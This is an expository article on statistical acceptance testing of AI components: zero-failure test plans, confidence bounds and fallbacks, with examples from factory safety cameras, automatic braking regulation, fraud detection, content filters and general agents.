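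Kim and colleagues presented this work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a way to measure extreme reliability. The failure rates they highlight on one template range from 0.025% to 0.061%, which is between three and four nines of reliability. The method needs some failures to work, so where a model never failed, they use the exact zero-failure bound, which is 0.00053% after a million cases. Those cases are not a million fresh trials, because they reuse stored answers.

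For acceptance, the main difficulty is undiscovered failures. In the camera example, detecting all 500 upright people still leaves an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate for upright people, which is 60 times the estimated overall rate. Kim and colleagues could check their confidence intervals against a very precise failure rate from a billion draws of stored answers. They report savings only for settings in which the intervals contained that rate about as often as they should. The factory has no such rate to check against. It could use the method to compare two detectors with known weaknesses, but acceptance would still require many failure-free trials of ordinary entries.

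### Proving part of the behaviour

For some programs, an engineer can prove that no failure is possible on a large part of the inputs and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that receives whole numbers, mostly small ones. For numbers below 50, the monitor takes a simple path that always gives the right result. A *solver*, software that checks logical formulas, can prove this in one step, and the proof covers 99.43% of expected inputs.

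The tester then samples only from the remaining 0.57%. If 299 such cases all pass, the failure rate among them is at most 1% at 95% confidence, and the overall failure rate is at most 0.0057%. Random sampling from all inputs would need about 52,000 trials without a failure to reach the same bound. At each step, Ray and Thakkar's program chooses between a proof and more sampling, based on which would reduce the uncertainty more efficiently. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, it needed up to about a hundred times fewer runs than sampling alone.

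The saving depends on knowing how often each input occurs. If numbers of 50 or more make up 5% of real inputs instead of 0.57%, the bound rises from 0.0057% to 0.05%. Ray and Thakkar also assume that the program always gives the same output for the same input. Their tool is for ordinary programs, whose branches a solver can follow individually.

A neural network that processes images is much harder to verify this way. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), nobody knows how to state formally that an image contains a car. Engineers can prove that certain small changes to an image don't alter a network's answer, but the proof methods don't scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

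Proofs can still help with the conventional software around the detector. Suppose 95% of people enter the work area through a gate, and engineers can prove that a simple interlock always stops the machine when the gate opens. The camera matters only for the other 5%. If it is 99% reliable for those entries, the machine stops in time for 99.95% of all entries. The camera's test must use people who avoid the gate, since they may be harder to detect than those who use it.

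### Understanding the design

Airliners meet their limit because engineers rely on more than testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers first identify what could go wrong and write requirements that prevent it. They then show that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the finished program follows the specification, and check that nothing else in the program can do harm. An *assurance case* sets out the evidence and reasoning so that others can challenge them.

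This work gives engineers grounds for believing that the system contains few or no faults, and conservative Bayesian inference can combine that belief with a feasible amount of failure-free testing. The approach assumes that the engineers have identified the dangers and understood the system correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and that many serious accidents arise when parts that each work as specified interact in unexpected ways.

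They consider this kind of assurance currently infeasible for learned components because engineers cannot inspect the results of training closely enough. Careful training and testing may make failures less common, but in their view that does not justify claiming that the failure rate is below a particular limit.

Their alternative is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can detect or override its mistakes. The National Academies similarly conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system must allow for its errors. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, should slow down until it can see more.

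Such a guard often relies on perception too. A program that checks whether a self-driving car is keeping a safe distance needs the positions of the other cars, and it may depend on another neural network to find them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and components for the guard and protecting it with further, simpler guards. The benefit again depends on whether these parts fail in the same situations.

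The factory's problem is easier because a pressure mat in front of the blade detects people by their weight, so dark overalls don't affect it and engineers can analyse it by conventional methods. If they can show that the mat misses at most one person in 10,000, the factory meets its injury target however badly the camera performs.

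## Which AI components suit a zero-failure test

People disagree about whether a learned component should have to pass a test that allows no failures. Some consider this the clearest rule a buyer can set, while others think it reflects a misunderstanding of how such components work.

### The dispute over banning failures

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues defend allowing no failures when testing age-estimation software for shop tills. They accept that a test may allow a few failures, but they think this suits their case poorly because testing the software is cheap and easy to repeat, and selling alcohol to a child is far worse than checking an adult's age. They also argue that the reason for allowing failures can be unclear. A test might let the software miss 1% of under-age faces because the shop accepts missing a few children in order to stop fewer adults, or because some of the test photographs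 are blurred, wrongly labelled or unreasonably hard. A tester who allows no failures has to fix these problems with the photographs first, so any remaining failure is due to the software. For this reason they call zero-failure testing "the most transparent approach", provided the test set is of high quality.

Wiesbrock holds that a single error doesn't prove a learned component unfit and that only the failure rate matters. He points to research on misclassified images, such as a panda mistaken for a gibbon, which suggests that counterexamples can always be found.

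The objection holds for pictures that somebody searched for, since a tester who may search freely for failures would reject every learned component. But the 299 entries in the camera's test are drawn at random, so a clean result supports a claim about the failure rate, which is what Wiesbrock asks for. A classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes a test of 299 random cases 97% of the time. The objection becomes stronger as the test gets longer, because the same classifier passes 4,603 cases only 63% of the time and 29,956 cases 5% of the time. A component that still makes some errors can therefore suit a zero-failure test if its failure rate is far enough below the limit.

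Cheap testing seems to be an argument against a zero-failure test. Such a test needs fewer trials, but that matters little if testing another thousand faces costs almost nothing. The tester can instead run a longer test that allows some failures and rejects fewer good products. Serious errors don't require a ban on failures either. After 60 faces without a miss, the software could still miss up to 4.9% of under-age customers, at 95% confidence. Five misses in 10,000 faces would lower that bound to about 0.11%, so the longer test would protect children far better.

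A tester can remove this ambiguity without requiring zero failures by stating separately how many labels may be wrong. The stop-sign paper discussed below does this.

The zero-failure rule works well for software at the tills mainly because the developer sets its threshold after the test, so no product is rejected. A component without an adjustable threshold fails the test if it makes a single error, so the buyer may reject one that meets the 99% requirement.

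### One target, two test plans

The choice of test plan can greatly change the number of images needed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* considers a stop-sign recogniser that should fail dangerously on at most 0.2% of stop signs, at 99.99% confidence. The paper's plan uses 100,000 images of stop signs and accepts the recogniser if it misses fewer than 149. A zero-failure plan for the same target needs 4,601 images.

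The table gives the chance that a recogniser passes each plan.

| True miss rate | 4,601 images, no misses | 100,000 images, fewer than 149 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.12% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Both plans reject a recogniser that misses 0.2% of signs, so both support the claim. But they treat a recogniser that misses 0.1%, half the permitted rate, very differently. In 100,000 images it will miss about 100 signs, give or take 10, so it will reach 149 in only about three tests in a million. In 4,601 images it will miss between four and five signs on average, with only a 1% chance of missing none.

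High confidence makes the ban on failures especially costly. At 95% confidence, the same recogniser would still pass 22% of the time.

The developer can choose a plan between these extremes, with 46,000 images and up to 57 misses allowed. It meets the same target and gives the 0.1% recogniser about a 95% chance of passing. With 4,601 images, a recogniser would have to miss only about one sign in 90,000 to have the same chance.

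The larger plan can permit 148 misses only if its 100,000 images are independent. If they show only 5,000 different signs, the test may amount to just 5,000 trials, as with the camera's repeated scenes. At 99.99% confidence, a test of that size permits no misses. A developer should therefore count the different signs before relying on the 148-miss allowance.

The paper also allows for wrong labels. If 0.1% of them are wrong, it assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. That uses up half of the 0.2% limit, so the recogniser must now miss fewer than 64 signs out of 100,000. A zero-failure plan with the same allowance needs 9,206 images. This answers the objection about ambiguity, because the buyer can see how much of the limit is allotted to wrong labels and how much to the recogniser.

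### Required cases and random cases

Part of the dispute arises because people use "test" to mean either a random sample from the operational profile, which measures how often the component fails, or a fixed list of cases that the component must handle. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues mean something like the second when they describe a carefully curated test set as an acceptance test, or as a specification of requirements if the developer uses it earlier.

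The factory could write such a list for the camera. It might include a person crouching behind a pallet, someone in dark overalls at night, and someone who trips and falls towards the blade. The factory can reasonably insist that the detector pass all of them. Wiesbrock's objection does not apply here, because the requirement concerns these particular cases and the detector violates it by failing any one of them.

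Passing the list, like passing regression tests, gives no reliability figure, even if the list has 299 cases or more. Passing on the camera's 299 random entries does give one, but those entries may include nobody who trips.

Requiring a component to pass every case on a list has an advantage over requiring a percentage, because adding a case can make the test harder but never easier. If a detector has to pass only 90% of the list, it fails with 17 passes out of 20, but it could pass with 27 out of 30 after someone adds ten easy cases. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that tests allowing a fixed number of failures also have this advantage, but tests allowing a fixed percentage don't.

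The factory can require both the list and the random sample. Adding the list cannot raise the risk of false acceptance, because it can only turn a pass into a rejection, but it can raise the risk of false rejection. A detector that handles each of 40 required cases in 99% of runs passes the whole list in only 67% of runs. The list should therefore contain cases that a good detector handles practically every time.

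### The American rule on automatic braking

A US regulation lists tests for automatic braking in new cars and requires a pass on every one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. The standard requires new cars to brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian is imminent. In track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must stop or slow down without touching the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

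Carmakers asked for a more lenient rule, such as passing a car that avoided contact in five out of seven runs. They pointed out that the standard for ordinary brakes, FMVSS 135, allows several attempts at some of its tests. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), so a car must avoid contact in every run. The agency said that the two standards involve different kinds of test, and that carmakers can meet the new one without repeated attempts.

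Under the carmakers' proposal, which requires five successes in seven runs, a car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass 85% of the time. If all seven runs had to succeed, the car would pass 21% of the time. With only one run, it would pass 80% of the time, so a ban on failures is strict only if there are enough runs. The standard doesn't limit how many tests NHTSA may run on a car. A car that avoids contact 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 20 runs and a 37% chance of getting through 100, so the carmaker needs a wide margin.

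NHTSA also rejected carmakers' request that the rule permit contact at up to 10 km/h. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death. This is a reason to count every contact as a failure, but a test could do that and still allow some failures.

The other main dispute was whether cars could meet the standard. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 research made contact in three of five tests with a braking car ahead, at about 5 km/h or less, and avoided contact in all other tests. The agency argued that cars were improving quickly. In a test where the car approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share of models that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. NHTSA also relied on its legal power to set standards that force carmakers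 to develop better technology.

A car that brakes for everything would pass the collision tests in FMVSS 127, so the standard also includes two tests for false braking. NHTSA acknowledges that these two tests don't cover every situation and intends to deal with other cases through recalls. It also acknowledges that a standard can't efficiently test all the variation on real roads. Passing FMVSS 127 therefore shows that a car handles the listed scenarios, but not what share of real emergencies it would handle.

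On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the standard's deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency sees "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" in time and worries that carmakers might be unable to sell some vehicles.

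The extension is still a proposal, though some reports describe it as final. Its other changes include a later deadline for small manufacturers, clearer tolerances for test speeds and a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The industry has also challenged the standard in court. The court put that case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

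The delay shows that demanding a pass in every run can hold things up when products have little margin, though it doesn't show that NHTSA was wrong to demand it. A regulator can wait for better products, but a factory that needs a detector this year may not be able to.

### Two products accepted despite failures

Companies also accept AI products that fail some of their tests. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes two that are now in use. One detects fraudulent card payments and must catch at least 98% of them. The other estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs, and at least 70% of its estimates must fall within a range set by an expert.

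Their method has four steps. The company sets the limit, then collects a sample that reflects real use. Next comes *bootstrapping*, in which a computer draws new samples from the results, with repetition, to see how much the score varies. Here it draws 1,000 such samples and takes a 95% interval from them. Finally, the evaluator calculates a *capability index*:

(average score − required score) / (average score − lower end of the interval)

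An index above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the requirement. The fraud model scored 1.98 and the deck model 1.12.

The fraud model missed 82 of 9,033 frauds, or 0.9%, against a limit of 2%. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1.1%, so the model clearly meets its requirement. The published interval for the share of frauds caught, 98.55% to 99.67%, is nearly three times as wide as it should be for 9,033 frauds and would fit a sample of about 1,100. This error overstates the uncertainty and doesn't affect the decision.

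A zero-failure test would probably have rejected this model. Demonstrating a 98% detection rate at 95% confidence takes 149 frauds without a miss, and a model that misses 0.9% of frauds would pass only 26% of the time. The company already had 9,033 frauds on record, so it had no reason to use such a short test.

The deck model was right on 35 of 42 images. Acceptance requires only a one-sided lower bound, which is about 71% at 95% confidence, so the model qualifies, though one more wrong image would have made it fail. The bootstrap interval starts at 71.4%, while the exact two-sided interval starts at 68.6%, below the requirement. Shadows, fog on the camera and containers the colour of the deck caused the errors, so the model's score could drop in a foggy month. Albertini and colleagues sensibly recommend monitoring it.

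A zero-failure test is particularly badly suited to a requirement as low as 70% accuracy. Nine images without an error would demonstrate 70% at 95% confidence, but a model that is right 83% of the time would pass only 19% of the time.

Bootstrapping, like the usual error bar, breaks down when a test has no failures. Every sample redrawn from 299 passes is also 299 passes, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the index divides by zero. Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, who all approved of bootstrapping, and two of them had supplied the products. The method is reasonable for products with many recorded failures, but a zero-failure test needs the exact bound.

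### A narrow detector with a safe fallback

The camera is a good candidate for a zero-failure test because its trials are easy to define and score, and the factory can draw them from real use. A *fallback*, a safe action the system takes when the component's output is uncertain, makes the camera a better candidate. For example, the machine could slow down when the detector reports an unclear image.

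In the stop-sign paper, missing a sign counts as a dangerous failure only if the recogniser gives no warning. Suppose the camera's detector misses 0.5% of people but gives a warning in nine out of ten of those cases, so that 0.05% of entries end in a miss without a warning. If the factory counts only those as failures, the detector passes a 299-trial test 86% of the time, compared with 22% if it gave no warnings.

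The factory can test the detector and its warnings together in this way, or it can measure the warnings separately. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* uses the second approach. It assumes that about 200 of the 100,000 test images lead to dangerous failures and that the recogniser gives a warning for 85 of them. At 99.99% confidence, this supports a claim that warnings catch at least 30% of dangerous failures. Because the recogniser was tested in Germany, the paper reserves part of the 0.2% limit for cars that leave the country, which lowers the permitted miss rate to 0.15%. Accounting for the warnings raises it to 0.21%.

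A zero-failure test can't show whether the warnings catch the detector's misses, because a passing test has no misses. A factory that wants to use a zero-failure test should therefore test the detector and fallback as one component. This also avoids combining two bounds, each with its own risk of error.

As with false alarms, the factory needs a separate limit on warnings, or a detector that always reports poor visibility would pass.

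### A classifier that may decline to answer

Some classifiers answer only when their confidence is high enough and pass the rest of the cases to a person. A hospital might use one to sort pictures of skin lesions. The classifier's reliability is the share of correct answers among the cases it answers, so only those cases count as trials. If it answers 60% of cases, 299 trials take about 500 pictures on average. The hospital can keep sampling pictures until the classifier has answered 299, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

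A zero-failure test is much easier to pass if a classifier can decline cases, because the developer can raise the confidence threshold until few errors remain. But the classifier can also pass by answering only the easiest tenth of cases, so a hospital needs to know the share of cases answered as well as the test result.

Developers want the lowest threshold that meets the requirement. Priye and colleagues use a procedure that finds it on the certification cases without raising the risk of error. It starts from a strict threshold chosen in advance, moves down through a fixed list of lower ones, and stops at the first that fails to qualify. For a single group, each threshold can be tested at the full 5% risk, because the procedure can't accept any inadequate threshold without first accepting the highest inadequate one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time.

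Suppose the hospital has 1,000 pictures and requires 99% reliability at 95% confidence. At the strictest threshold, the classifier answers 400, all correctly, and qualifies. At the second threshold, it answers 600, again all correctly. At the third, it answers 800 and gets one wrong. If no failures are allowed, the hospital has to stop at the second threshold, and doctors read the other 400 pictures. The exact bound allows up to three errors in 800 answers, so a plan that allows failures would accept the third threshold and leave doctors only 200 pictures to read. Banning failures would double the doctors' work without supporting a stronger claim about the classifier's answers.

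Priye and colleagues list what the developer must fix before drawing the certification cases: the confidence score, the division into groups, the order for trying the thresholds, and the population the cases come from. A separate guarantee for each type of lesion may be hard to obtain, because the rare types have the fewest pictures and the classifier may decline them most often.

A classifier that can decline cases suits a zero-failure test if people can handle the cases it declines and the developer has only a few hundred labelled cases. With thousands of labelled cases, a test that allows some errors is usually better.

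### A language model used as a filter

To test how often a filter misses harmful messages, the operator needs 299 harmful messages, and these may be hard to find. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, people have to read roughly 299,000 random messages to collect 299 harmful ones. Frauds were rarer in the card company's data, at one payment in 12,000, so 299 frauds would be spread across about 3.6 million payments.

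The operator can't save work by testing the filter only on messages it has already blocked, because it would pass however many others it had missed. User complaints would add some of the missed messages, but only those that somebody noticed and reported.

Developers often test a filter on harmful messages they wrote themselves or took from a public collection. This fixed list is useful for checking that a new version still blocks every known attack, but it doesn't show what share of real attacks the filter would stop.

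Current filters may also be too unreliable for a strict zero-failure test. Jawad and colleagues certified prompts against limits of 10% to 30% missed attacks. A filter that misses 5% of attacks would pass a 299-attack test about once in 4.6 million attempts. A test with a 10% limit and some allowed failures would give the filter's operator a usable limit on its miss rate.

A zero-failure test is better suited to a narrow filter with an adjustable threshold, such as one that stops a customer-service chatbot from giving out card numbers. Card numbers have a recognisable form, and scoring is simple. The developer can set the threshold the way Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set an age threshold, then report how many harmless answers the filter blocks. A filter for harmful advice in general has no comparable boundary, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure.

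### A general agent

An agent that may receive any task on a computer is the least suitable of the four. Before testing it, the tester has to define a random task. Correcting a spelling mistake and rebuilding a company's accounts are both tasks, and the agent's measured reliability depends almost entirely on how many of each the sample contains.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, rates agents by *time horizon*, the length of task an agent completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR states time horizons at 50% and 80% success, both far below 99%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails 20 times as often as the requirement allows, and its first failure comes, on average, on the fifth task. It would pass even a test for 90% reliability, which requires 29 tasks without a failure, only about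 once in 650 attempts.

Shorter tasks are easier, so an agent with a long time horizon at 50% may reach 99% on much shorter ones. A rough calculation shows how much shorter. Suppose that an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, and that its chance of making a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the work. The task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is then

10 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.145 hours

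or just under nine minutes. On the same assumption, it would complete 80% of tasks lasting 3.2 hours.

If the agent's measured time horizon at 80% is shorter than that, its success rate rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, and the nine-minute estimate is too optimistic. For example, if the 80% horizon is two hours and success follows a *logistic* (S-shaped) curve against the logarithm of task length, the 99% horizon is about three minutes. Both curves extend far beyond the two measured points, so they are useful for choosing which tasks to try but can't certify anything. Neither curve would show, for instance, if an agent failed 2% of even the shortest tasks because it misread instructions.

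Testing an agent directly on long tasks takes more than seven working weeks if a reviewer needs an hour to check each of the 299 results. The tester can stop at the first failure, so an agent with 80% reliability would need only a small part of this work, but the test would show little about how reliable the agent is. Running a fixed number of tasks and reporting the failure rate with an exact confidence bound would be more useful.

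An agent suits the test better if the developer gives it one defined job. For example, an agent might handle refund requests of up to 50 euros, while an ordinary program blocks larger payments and a member of staff takes over when the agent is unsure. Each request is one trial, past requests show what customers ask for, and the accounts department can check each decision against written rules. The company could draw 299 new requests at random and require the agent to handle all of them correctly. If the company later gave the agent cancellations as well, it would need a new test for those.
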